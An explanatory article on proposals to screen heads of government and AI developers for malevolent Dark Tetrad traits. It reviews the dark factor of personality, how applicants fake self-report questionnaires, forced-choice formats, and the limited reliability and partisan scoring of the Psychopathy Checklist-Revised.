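# Screening political leaders and AI developers for malevolent traits

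## What malevolence means and why some want to screen for it

Screening for malevolent traits is a proposal to test people who hold or seek great power, such as heads of government and developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to keep high scorers away from that power. Malevolent traits are lasting dispositions to harm or exploit others, or to enjoy their suffering. Psychologists have studied such traits for decades in prisons, universities and workplaces, but the proposal to use their tests to protect humanity's long-term future is much newer. Althaus and Baumann set it out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours has since suggested, in *Risks from malevolent actors*, that "non-malevolence" could become a condition of political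 office or of influence over powerful new technologies. It also notes that it knows of very little work on the topic, and that it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others.

### The Dark Tetrad and the dark factor

Most of this work uses the Dark Tetrad, the overlapping traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped the first three as the "Dark Triad" in 2002, and later researchers added sadism. Each trait ranges from behaviour most people will recognise in a colleague to conduct that is very rare.

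| Trait | What it involves | Everyday example | Extreme example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little regard for morality | Flattering a superior to win a promotion | Killing former friends to secure one's hold on power |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration | Steering every conversation back to one's own achievements | Building a nationwide cult around oneself |
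| Psychopathy | Callousness, lack of guilt and manipulativeness, in most definitions joined by impulsive or antisocial conduct | Letting a colleague take the blame and feeling no guilt about it | Committing a planned murder for gain, without remorse |
| Sadism | Taking pleasure in the suffering of others | Enjoying a political opponent's harmless mishap | Watching torture for pleasure |

The four categories are not clear-cut. Diao (2024), in *Reimagining malevolence*, points out that psychologists have long argued over whether Machiavellianism differs from psychopathy at all, and that attempts to separate sadism from psychopathy have mostly failed. "Psychopathy" also covers two rather different kinds of person. Both care little about others, but one is cold and emotionally stable while the other is impulsive and volatile.

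Because of this overlap, the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that all such traits stem from one disposition, the dark factor of personality, or D. They define D as a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The benefit may be money, status or a feeling of superiority. The belief might be that the world is a competitive jungle, or that stupid people deserve to be exploited. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) explains how the traits express the same core with different emphasis. A person high in psychopathy may hardly notice the harm, a person high in Machiavellianism notices it and does not care, and a sadist gains something from the harm itself.

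The idea is modelled on general intelligence. People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the rest, just as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, the 2018 research drew on three online surveys of more than 2,500 people, who rated how much they agreed with claims, for example that people who never cut corners will struggle to get ahead. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which each answer reflects one factor common to all the statements and another specific to a single trait. The common factor, D, predicted behaviour, and the separate traits rarely improved the prediction. In a follow-up, people's rank on D stayed much the same over four years.

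Some psychologists doubt that D is a new discovery. According to *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026), they think older personality models already describe the common core as low Agreeableness or low Honesty-Humility (a dimension that covers sincerity, fairness and modesty). A bigger problem for screening is that any single score loses information. Diao separates callousness, the absence of concern for others, from antagonism, an active drive to hurt them, and an employer or an electorate might reasonably fear one more than the other. A trait score also does not predict particular acts. *General Exploitation Theory* (2026) notes that models of dark personality do not by themselves specify when a person will take advantage of someone.

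D and the traits under it are matters of degree. Althaus and colleagues (2024), in *What is malevolence?*, stress that labels such as "psychopath" and "narcissist" depend on fairly arbitrary cut-off points, which sometimes differ between countries. In one survey they cite, over a fifth of more than 37,000 people agreed that they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then receive two. No test can therefore separate malevolent people from everyone else unless someone chooses the score at which concern begins. A high scorer may also hold sincere moral convictions, so devotion to a good cause does not rule the traits out.

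### The argument for screening

Althaus and Baumann claim that people with strongly malevolent traits often reach power. Their main examples are Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin turned on former comrades and gave detailed instructions for torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' deaths filmed. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often crave power and fame, and where the rule of law has collapsed, people who hesitate to betray or kill are at a disadvantage.

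Later research supports the claim about motivation better than the claim about success. *Climbing the Dark Ladder* (2025) reports that the Dark Triad traits share a drive for status. However, an assertive, outgoing manner, which many kind people also have, seemed to help most in achieving status. The study looked at status based on prestige, and hostility may be more useful to people who rise by intimidation. Some malevolent traits hold people back. Althaus and colleagues cite research that links psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, to imprisonment and homelessness.

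Leaders' characters seem to matter, at least in autocracies. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. Advanced technology would increase the harm a malevolent leader could do, and Althaus and Baumann are most worried about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. A reckless person in charge of developing it might ignore warning signs and skip precautions, and one who readily makes threats could turn a dispute between rival powers into a catastrophe. In their worst case, a dictator has obedient AI and a way to copy a human mind onto a computer, and so never has to die or step down. If that dictator were a sadist, nobody would be left to intervene. Althaus and Baumann also note that some methods of training AI to behave well rely on feedback from a person, whose character could then matter a great deal.

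History suggests that people cannot be relied on to spot malevolent leaders and refuse to follow them. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long. Churchill remarked on that mistake, then added that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann concede that politicians may have made such remarks to strengthen alliances. They put more weight on people's general tendency to be quick to see malice in their political opponents and slow to see it on their own side.

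The last step concerns common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Many people suspected Hitler, Mao and Stalin, but a private suspicion is of little use when others can dismiss it as slander and the accuser risks reprisals. Althaus and Baumann argue that a trusted test could act as an "objective arbiter of good intentions", so that people who had each suspected a candidate could act together. The test would have to be accurate and very hard to fake, strong norms would have to require leaders to take it, and the public would have to believe the result. The last condition looks especially difficult, because supporters who explain away a leader's misdeeds can also explain away a test score.

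Althaus and Baumann's case rests more on how much could go wrong than on any measured effect of malevolent leaders, and they acknowledge its gaps. They call the evidence that ties such leaders to broad dangers such as war and extremism "fairly weak", and describe themselves as "only somewhat confident" in the connection. Historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great harm, which would inflate the link. Extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact than individual personalities, but Althaus and Baumann concentrate on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. They also acknowledge that power tends to corrupt, and to the extent that it does, a reassuring test result before someone takes office would predict less about how that person behaves afterwards. Any real test would also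 miss some malevolent people and wrongly flag others, and a government could misuse it to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

### Strategic malevolence

Advocates of screening worry most about strategic malevolence, the combination of malevolent traits with enough self-control and social skill to avoid detection. People like this are unlikely to have a diagnosis or a criminal record. Clinicians usually diagnose someone who has severe problems and seeks help, or whose crime leads to an evaluation. Someone who is callous but disciplined and otherwise mentally healthy has no reason to see a therapist and will generally stay out of court.

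This skews the research too, because many studies of psychopathy recruit prisoners and so describe people who got caught. One of the standard instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), has 20 items, which a trained assessor rates using an interview and the person's records. It counts cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, but also impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that people who are high on the first three traits and low on the last two are probably more dangerous than people who are high on all five, but they get a lower total score on the checklist. A brain-based test developed on diagnosed psychopaths would have the same bias.

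Diao suggests Reinhard Heydrich, one of the chief organisers of the Holocaust, as a possible example of someone without the obvious warning signs. Heydrich kept strictly professional relations with colleagues and joined the Nazi Party because his fiancée urged him to and he had few other options. There are few anecdotes of him being personally cruel or holding grudges. He stands out for how little he cared about the people whose murder he organised. Diao adds that the lack of anecdotes may only mean that Heydrich is less well known than Hitler or Stalin.

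Althaus and colleagues observe that callousness and impulsiveness tend to occur together. This is somewhat reassuring, because impulsiveness is generally bad for a career. People who are both callous and strategic should therefore be rarer than callous people in general, though it is hard to say by how much, since their defining feature is that they escape notice.

Many narcissists can conceal their traits without meaning to, because they believe their own story. Althaus and colleagues describe the cult leader Amy Carlson, who usually believed she was a deity called "Mother God" but admitted at least twice that she was an ordinary human, once in tears in front of her followers. A test that looks for signs of lying would miss someone who sincerely believes they are humanity's saviour.

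Althaus and Baumann propose developing manipulation-proof measures, which are tests that people cannot easily game. They discuss ratings by former associates, background checks and recordings of brain activity, and find difficulties with each. No manipulation-proof measure existed when Althaus and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024.

### Whom to test, and at what point

In April 2024 a follow-up post on the same forum was more optimistic and sketched how organisations might use better tests if they had them. It listed four groups that might be tested: political candidates, civil servants and others who shape policy, staff at companies that develop advanced AI, and staff at organisations inspired by effective altruism. Testing could begin where mistakes would do less harm, for example in smaller AI companies before the leading ones and in administrative posts before elected office.

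The post distinguished between screening at selection, at promotion and at later review. A political party might test people before letting them stand for election, again before offering them a ministry, and once more before re-election or after worrying behaviour. One practical advantage of testing early is that turning down an applicant is easier than dismissing an employee. But a test before promotion may be easier to justify, because people expect more of a prime minister than of a local councillor.

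An organisation would also have to decide how to use the results. It could reject anyone above a set score, or it could treat the score as one piece of evidence that a hiring manager weighs with the rest. The post treated the second use as an easier first step, even for those who hope for binding thresholds in the end. It also argued that noisy screening is probably better than none, though it granted that organisations already screen people in an indirect and disorganised way. That argument is fair when the score is only one piece of evidence, but much weaker when the score is binding, because a single error can then end a career. A psychologist who had written a doctorate on the subject replied that tests which are harder to game also tend to be much noisier, so the easily faked ones often remain more useful for predictions about individuals.

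### Terms for judging a test

*Reliability* is the consistency of a test's results. Moshagen and colleagues had 77 people answer their 70-item questionnaire on D twice, about five weeks apart, and the two sets of scores agreed closely. *Validity* is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high. In the same research, people with higher D scores were more likely to cheat in a task where cheating let them skip some tedious work. These participants were anonymous and had no job at stake, so the results do not show how the questionnaire would perform with a candidate for high office.

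The remaining terms describe how well a test separates people who have a trait from people who do not. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags. A test that flags 70 out of 100 such people has a sensitivity of 70%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the trait whom the test clears, so a test that clears 90 out of 100 of them has a specificity of 90%. Both depend on the cut-off, since lowering it flags more people with the trait but also more people without it.

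*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a test scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At 0.8, the person with the trait gets the higher score in 80 out of 100 such pairs. Researchers often use AUC to compare tests because it does not depend on any one cut-off, but an organisation that wants a binding result still has to choose a cut-off.

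## Questionnaires people fill in about themselves, and how they are faked

A self-report inventory is a list of statements that people rate by how well each one describes them. These inventories are cheap and quick to use, and much of the research on malevolent traits relies on them. Their weakness is that the people being tested decide what to admit.

### From statements to scores

The Short Dark Tetrad, which Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published in 2021, has 28 statements, seven for each trait. The Machiavellianism statements are about keeping secrets and flattering useful people, and the narcissism statements are about being special and being a born leader. Some of the sadism statements are about getting excited by fist fights and knowing how to hurt people with words. Many of the psychopathy statements are about recklessness, fights and trouble with the law, so a callous but disciplined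 person could answer them truthfully and still score low.

The Honesty-Humility scale covers similar traits, but a low score is the warning sign. It is part of the HEXACO inventory, which measures six broad dimensions of personality. People report, for example, whether they would refuse to flatter a boss even if flattery worked, and whether they would steal a fortune if nobody could ever catch them.

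Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2020), in *Development of Dark Tetrad Research Forms for the U.S. Air Force*, describe step by step how they built an inventory that includes a sadism scale. They wrote about 50 statements for each dark trait, covering high, middling and low levels. The narcissism statements ranged from deserving the best of everything to being no better than anyone else. They tested the statements on 747 recruits and 500 online workers and kept those that fitted together statistically. Two or three runs of the software had often been enough for ordinary personality traits, but the dark traits took dozens, and the team had to delete many statements.

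The finished questionnaire has seven statements per trait, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6. Suppose someone answers 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4 to five statements about enjoying cruelty, and 2 and 1 to two statements about disliking it. The last two answers become 4 and 5, and the average of all seven is 4.1.

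That number means little without norms, which are the scores of a comparison group. Among 504 online workers who answered honestly, the average sadism score was 2.45, with a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out scores are) of 0.68. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. A score of 4.1 is about two and a half standard deviations above it, so very few people would score higher. But online workers may be a poor comparison group for ministers or company founders.

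Drasgow and colleagues measured reliability by how consistently people answered the statements within each scale, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. Reliability ranged from 0.63 for Machiavellianism to 0.76 for narcissism, with sadism at 0.68. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of one minus the reliability, which for sadism is about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. An error of that size is tolerable in research that averages hundreds of people, but large for a decision about one person's career.

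### What honest answers predict

Questionnaire scores are informative when people answer honestly. In the Air Force research, people with higher scores on dark traits agreed more with excuses for unethical conduct, such as the idea that victims of mistreatment usually brought it on themselves. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Correlations with misbehaviour at work were weaker, from 0.12 for narcissism to 0.32 for Machiavellianism. The respondents also reported their own misbehaviour, so some of the link may reflect only their willingness to admit bad things.

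Drasgow and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues, which pooled 245 samples with almost 44,000 people and found that all three Dark Triad traits were associated with more misconduct at work. They cite a laboratory experiment by Dennis Reidy and colleagues in which sadism predicted unprovoked aggression separately from psychopathy. These findings fall far short of showing that the traits predict how someone would behave with an army or a powerful AI system.

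### How far people can shift their scores

The standard way to study faking is to ask some people to answer honestly and others to make a good impression, then compare their average scores. In *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality* (Walker and MacCann, 2024), 143 psychology students rated themselves honestly and 147 rated themselves while imagining that they badly wanted a job. The second group scored 0.85 standard deviations lower on a short psychopathy scale and 0.62 lower on a short Machiavellianism scale. Their scores for grandiose narcissism hardly changed. But they scored 1.42 standard deviations higher on a longer Machiavellianism scale, probably because it includes statements about working hard and thinking ahead, which applicants would want to agree with.

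Other experiments show smaller shifts. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier studies of psychopathy scales and found that scores fell by an average of 0.40 when people tried to look good and rose by 1.88 when they tried to look bad. One reason for the difference is that most people have little room to lower their scores. In Walker and MacCann's study, students who answered honestly averaged 1.87 on the five-point psychopathy scale, and those who wanted the job averaged 1.33. Someone whose honest score was 4 would have to drop nearly four standard deviations to match the second group, but would need no special skill to do it, since they could give the same answers as everyone else. The average shift among ordinary students therefore understates how far a malevolent person could lower their score.

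Honesty-Humility offers no escape. Walker and MacCann cite earlier experiments in which people altered their answers to the HEXACO inventory as well.

Real job applicants seem to fake less than people in experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) found larger effects of faking in the laboratory than in actual selection. An earlier meta-analysis of rating scales, cited in *Does multidimensional forced-choice prevent faking?* (Wetzel, Frick and Brown, 2020), found effects ranging from 0.11 standard deviations for extraversion to 0.45 for conscientiousness. These figures concern ordinary traits, which applicants may feel less need to hide than sadism.

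Some people's scores can also change much more than the average does. Estimates of how many people fake range from 14% to 40%, with a consensus around 25% (Frick, 2021, *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*). If a quarter of applicants fake, the rest answer honestly and the average rises by 0.45 standard deviations, then the fakers' scores must have risen by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the group into the top 4%.

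### Whether people with dark traits fake better

There is little evidence so far on whether manipulative people are also the best at faking tests, and it does not show that they are. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which Dinić and Bošković gave the Short Dark Tetrad twice to 104 people in Serbia, once with instructions to answer honestly and once with instructions to answer as if applying for a job. Under the job instructions, psychopathy and sadism scores fell, narcissism scores rose and Machiavellianism scores stayed the same.

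When faking, people who had scored high on Machiavellianism in the honest round exaggerated their cooperativeness and good conduct less than others did. Dinić and Bošković suggest that they may hold back to stay believable, which would make their faking harder to detect. But the sample was small and mostly young women, and the researchers could identify Machiavellian people only by their own answers, so anyone who also hid the trait in the honest round would have counted as low in it.

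Intelligence does not seem to help people fake these questionnaires much either. Wetzel and colleagues compared intelligence scores with how closely people's answers matched an ideal applicant's profile and found correlations near zero. The desirable answer on an ordinary questionnaire is usually obvious, so skill may add little.

### Validity scales, warnings and overclaiming

Test designers have tried to catch fakers with validity scales, sometimes called lie scales. These contain flattering claims that are true of almost no one, such as never having told a lie, and someone who makes many of them is suspected of faking. Clinical inventories such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory include such scales, but US employment law may treat those inventories as medical examinations.

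An assessor using a validity scale cannot easily tell a liar from an unusually upright person, and may also mistake a malevolent person for a candid one. When participants in Dinić and Bošković's study answered honestly, those high in psychopathy and sadism were the least inclined to exaggerate their moral qualities, so they would have looked frank. One scale in that study, which detects people who deny even everyday complaints such as mild headaches, had no significant relation to any of the four dark traits. A disciplined faker could also pass by admitting a few harmless faults.

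Warnings are easy to add and seem to help a little. In recent research with thousands of job applicants, telling people about the consequences of using AI on a test reduced the number who reported using it. This is weak evidence, because a warning may only make people less willing to admit it. Warnings are also least likely to deter someone who is callous, confident and seeking great power.

Overclaiming items ask people how familiar they are with a list of names or concepts, some of which are invented. Anyone who claims to know the invented ones is exaggerating. This could expose a boastful narcissist, but a sadist who wants to seem kind has no reason to claim knowledge of a book that does not exist. The Air Force project included a cruder kind of trick statement, about running two miles in two minutes, to catch careless respondents. Most people in one round of online testing passed these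 checks, yet about 80% of the data was unusable.

### Forced choice

The most promising countermeasure is to have people choose between statements that look equally good or equally bad, instead of rating statements one at a time. One block in Wetzel and colleagues' questionnaire groups statements about having no interest in other people's problems (low agreeableness), being a loner (low extraversion), and disliking oneself (high neuroticism, a tendency towards distress). On a rating scale, an applicant would disagree with all three. Here the applicant has to rank them, and none of the six possible orders makes a clearly better impression than the others.

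Suppose someone ranks being a loner first, disliking oneself second and lack of interest in others last. That gives three comparisons, one for each pair of statements. The scoring model assumes that each statement has some usefulness *t* for describing the person:

*t* = *μ* + *λη* + *ε*

Here *η* is the person's level on the trait, *λ* is how strongly the statement reflects that trait, *μ* is how readily people choose the statement in general, and *ε* is random error. The person ranks the statement with the highest *t* first. A computer then works out which trait levels best explain the person's rankings across all 20 blocks.

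Wetzel and colleagues randomly assigned 1,867 people to one of three versions of the questionnaire. One group used a rating scale, and another ranked statements within closely matched blocks. A third also ranked statements, but seven of its blocks contained one attractive statement. In one of these, for example, a statement about warming to people quickly replaced "loner". Everyone answered honestly first and later answered as if applying for a master's degree in psychology. Conscientiousness rose by 1.62 standard deviations on the rating scale, 0.63 with the loosely matched blocks and 0.47 with the closely matched ones. Experts trying to give ideal answers raised it by 3.06 on the rating scale but only 0.74 with the closely matched blocks.

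Forced choice reduced the inflation in the group's scores, but it was hardly better than the rating scale at keeping individuals in the right order, which screening depends on. When people answered honestly, the average correlation between their traits and outcomes such as health and social activities was 0.22 for the rating scale and 0.19 for the matched forced-choice blocks. When they faked, it fell to around 0.10 in both. In each format, people's faked scores were only weakly related to their honest ones.

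Dark traits are even harder to measure. The Air Force team also built a forced-choice version of its inventory, in which people chose which of two statements described them better. The table shows its reliability when people answered honestly, and how scores changed when people imagined applying for their dream job.

| Trait | Reliability, rating scale | Reliability, forced choice | Shift when faking, rating scale | Shift when faking, forced choice |
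|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| Narcissism | 0.76 | 0.57 | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| Psychopathy | 0.68 | 0.43 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Sadism | 0.68 | 0.36 | −0.24 | +0.31 |

The smaller shifts for Machiavellianism and psychopathy look like progress, but people trying to impress an employer scored higher on sadism. The forced-choice sadism scale had a reliability of 0.36, so it mostly measured noise. Valone and Meade (2024), in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, followed best practice in building forced-choice and ordinary measures of dark traits, and found that forced choice did not reduce faking. But an earlier undergraduate project that inspired the Air Force version had found substantial resistance to faking.

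Harmless statements that sound as bad as enjoying someone's pain are probably hard to find. Frick notes that when the statements in a block are poorly matched, people agree on which order looks best and can fake it. Matching also depends on the job. In one experiment, people claimed to be more agreeable when applying to be a nurse than a manager, so blocks matched for recruits might not work for party leaders.

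Forced choice also makes people harder to compare. A person who chooses between a callous statement and a vain one shows which fits better, but not how well either fits, so a mildly unpleasant person could make the same choices as an extremely malevolent one. Statistical models can recover some of the missing information. But in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) ran simulations and found the scores too unreliable in most conditions resembling real use.

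### Answers written by AI chatbots

Forced-choice tests are designed to make the best answer hard to identify, but an AI chatbot may still be able to pick it out. Wilfrid Laurier University's *Can a computer outfake a human* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 faked better than people did, even on an assessment meant to be harder to fake. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and far more capable models have been released since. An applicant may not even need to ask for flattering answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) notes that language models can drift towards socially preferred answers unprompted when they fill in questionnaires.

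Applicants do not seem to have used chatbots this way on a large scale at first. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, compared applicants' scores from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to Deeper Signals, an assessment company, their data covered more than a million applicants, three tests and 27 months on either side of the release. Average scores barely changed, including on the personality test. Dabdoub and Pool explain that copying questions into a chatbot was tedious because one test was timed and the personality items appeared one at a time.

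That comparison ends in early 2025, and self-reported use has been growing. In the research on warnings, fewer than 3% of applicants in 2024 admitted to using generative AI, and the share was higher in 2025. Supervised testing without phones or computers would remove most of the problem, but it wouldn't stop people from working out the right answers themselves or practising with a chatbot the evening before.

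### The case for keeping gameable tests

The psychologist William McAuliffe warned in a comment on the 2024 forum post that tests that are harder to game are also noisier. McAuliffe had at first expected behavioural tasks and analysis of people's writing to reduce faking, but had grown much more pessimistic. Getting a stronger signal from a hard-to-game test might require something as invasive as collecting, without permission, everything a person has written online. McAuliffe also disputed that the topic is neglected, because several branches of psychology already study it, and doubted that many people should change careers to work on it.

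The Air Force results support McAuliffe's point about noise. When people answered honestly, the rating-scale version accounted for 13% of the differences in their reported misbehaviour at work, and the forced-choice version for 3%. When they faked, the figures were 9% and 1%. The rating-scale version, though easy to fake, still predicted more, at least among ordinary people pretending to want a job.

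Clare Diane Harris replied that self-reports were "(worse than) useless" for screening but still valuable in anonymous, low-stakes research. Such research could show, for example, whether malevolent traits go together with fanatical beliefs. Harris's verdict makes sense when people have a strong motive to hide their traits, because a binding cut-off would then reject those who admit to dark traits and pass those who conceal them. This could leave an organisation with a more deceptive group than it started with. A high score would still deserve attention, since few people exaggerate their cruelty when they want a job, but a low score would offer almost no reassurance.

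Clare Diane Harris wanted more research on methods that do not depend on what people choose to admit, such as covert integrity tests like those some police forces use, and recordings of brain activity or pupil size. Many of the published effects are small, so Harris suggested combining several measures whose errors are unrelated. Cost matters less when screening for only a few very powerful posts, which partly answers McAuliffe's doubt that such methods could work at scale. In a later comment, Harris agreed that most measures could change an estimate of whether someone is malevolent, and was most interested in which ones give the most information for their cost and invasiveness.

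## The Psychopathy Checklist: ratings from interviews and records

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) is a 20-item checklist that an assessor rates using an interview and the person's records. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published the first version in 1980, and forensic psychologists, who assess people for courts and prisons, often call the current version the "gold standard" for measuring psychopathy. It is harder to cheat on than a questionnaire because the assessor interviews the person and can check their answers against the records. But Hare designed it for prisoners and forensic psychiatric patients, who usually have long files, and few politicians or company founders have comparable records.

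### How an assessment works

The interview covers set topics, but the assessor can ask follow-up questions. The assessor also reads case files and may talk to people who know the person. Suppose someone says they left a job by choice, but the file shows their employer dismissed them for fraud. The assessor can treat the story as evidence of lying, and may learn something about the person's remorse from how they explain the discrepancy.

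The assessor then gives each item 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it clearly applies, judging the person's whole life and not just recent behaviour. The total runs from 0 to 40. Researchers commonly take 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, but DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues call that number arbitrary in *Statement of Concerned Experts* (2020). Assessors can also work from files alone. High scorers tend to get slightly lower totals that way, so some researchers use a threshold of about 25 for file-only ratings, according to *The Risk, Need, and Responsivity Relevance of Working Alliance*.

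Eighteen of the items fall into four facets, which Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) list in full in *Corporate Psychopathy*. The first two facets make up Factor 1, which concerns how a person treats and feels about others. The last two make up Factor 2, an unstable and antisocial way of life.

| Factor | Facet | Items | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
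| 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness, refusal to accept responsibility | 8 |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsiveness, irresponsibility | 10 |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, loss of parole or similar release, many kinds of crime | 10 |
| Neither | None | Promiscuity, many short-term relationships | 4 |

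Hare and colleagues also produced a Youth Version for adolescents and a 12-item Screening Version, which is scored out of 24. A score of 18 on the Screening Version roughly corresponds to 30 on the full checklist. Hare and the psychologist Paul Babiak developed the B-Scan for use in business.

### Two people with the same total

The total can hide large differences, as these two invented people show.

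| Part of the checklist | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 8 | 2 |
| Affective | 7 | 3 |
| Lifestyle | 3 | 8 |
| Antisocial | 1 | 6 |
| Other items | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** |

Person A is charming and dishonest and feels almost no remorse, but holds down a job, plans ahead and has no criminal record. Person B acts on impulse, drifts between jobs and has been in trouble since childhood, but feels some guilt afterwards. Both score slightly below the average of about 22 for male offenders.

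Someone like Person A could hardly reach 30, because Factor 1 contributes at most 16 points and the other 14 would have to come from traits such as impulsiveness, irresponsibility and delinquency. A screening programme would pass both people with a cutoff of 30 and reject both with a cutoff of 20, although only Person A has the callous but disciplined profile that most worries Althaus and Baumann.

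An organisation could use the Factor 1 score instead of the total. Whether that would work depends on how well assessors agree about traits such as charm and remorse, and on what those traits predict.

### How far assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance. The PCL-R manual reports ICCs between 0.86 and 0.94 for single ratings, but agreement in real cases is much lower. Most figures like the manual's come from research with specially trained raters, and according to Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges*, research teams also retrain or replace unreliable raters.

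| Setting | ICC for the total score |
|---|---|
| Research samples in the PCL-R manual | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 102 Canadian criminal cases | 0.59 |
| 29 US cases about confining sexual offenders after their sentences | 0.58 |
| Belgian offenders whom different raters scored in prison and in hospital | 0.42 |
| 23 Texas cases about confining sexual offenders, with opposing experts | 0.39 |

DeMatteo and colleagues report that at an ICC of about 0.6, the 95% confidence interval around an average score would run from the 11th to the 89th percentile. An offender who gets an average score could therefore plausibly belong near the bottom or the top of the group.

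Some of this disagreement is linked to which side the expert worked for. In 14 of the 23 Texas cases, the two sides' experts differed by more than six points, and the state's expert gave the higher score each time. Random error should produce gaps that large less than 5% of the time. In the 29 US cases, prosecution experts scored nearly half of the offenders at 30 or above, while defence experts scored fewer than a tenth of the same offenders that high.

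Scores also depend partly on who does the rating. Palo Alto University describes a study of 558 Texas offenders in which differences between evaluators accounted for about 32% of the variation in total scores. Evaluators who had attended a training workshop differed less. Factor 1 is generally less reliable than Factor 2, although the evaluators in this study differed most on the lifestyle facet.

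### Scoring for the side that pays

The court figures alone do not prove that experts favour whoever hires them, because lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, and cases with unusually large disagreements may be more likely to go to trial. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out both explanations in an experiment, reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013).

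They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99, a more structured tool for estimating the risk of sexual reoffending. In return, the experts agreed to do paid consulting a few weeks later. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states took the training and 108 came back to score files for $100 each. A lawyer met each of them for up to 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to a randomly assigned half and as a defence lawyer to the other half. All but four of the experts thought they were helping with a large ongoing case, but they were all scoring the same old files with the identifying details removed.

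On three of the four files, the "prosecution" experts gave higher PCL-R scores than the "defence" experts, by about three points on average, with effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Random error would produce a gap that large in under 3% of pairs. The fourth file described someone with very few psychopathic traits, which left less room for disagreement.

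The bias was weaker on the Static-99, which requires less judgement. Not every expert showed it, as Murrie points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. When the researchers later sent the participants their scores, people in public service thought private practitioners were the ones at risk of bias, and older and younger experts suspected each other of it.

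If a short meeting with a stranger can move scores by three points, an employer could plausibly move them further. A psychologist hired by a party to assess its own candidate, or by a founder-appointed board to assess the founder, would know which result the client wanted. Palo Alto University recommends that assessors avoid learning who requested the assessment until they have made their first ratings. That would help with an unknown job applicant, but an assessor would recognize a prime minister and probably has political opinions too.

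### Predicting violence and reoffending

People with higher scores break rules and commit crimes more often, but the link is modest. A 2005 meta-analysis by Laura Guy and colleagues covered 273 results from prisons and psychiatric institutions, including some from other versions of the checklist. The correlation between total scores and physical violence was 0.17, so scores accounted for about 3% of the differences in who was violent. For aggression in general, the correlation was 0.23.

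Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*, defend the checklist and argue that a correlation of 0.17 is not trivial. Correlations shrink when an outcome is rare, and by their estimate this one implies a gap of almost three points between the average scores of violent and non-violent people. Murrie and colleagues created a gap of about the same size by telling experts which side they were on.

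Most of the recent studies that Olver and colleagues describe report AUCs between 0.58 and 0.66 for aggression in institutions. One study found an AUC of 0.65 for serious violence but 0.48, no better than guessing, for infractions involving verbal or physical aggression.

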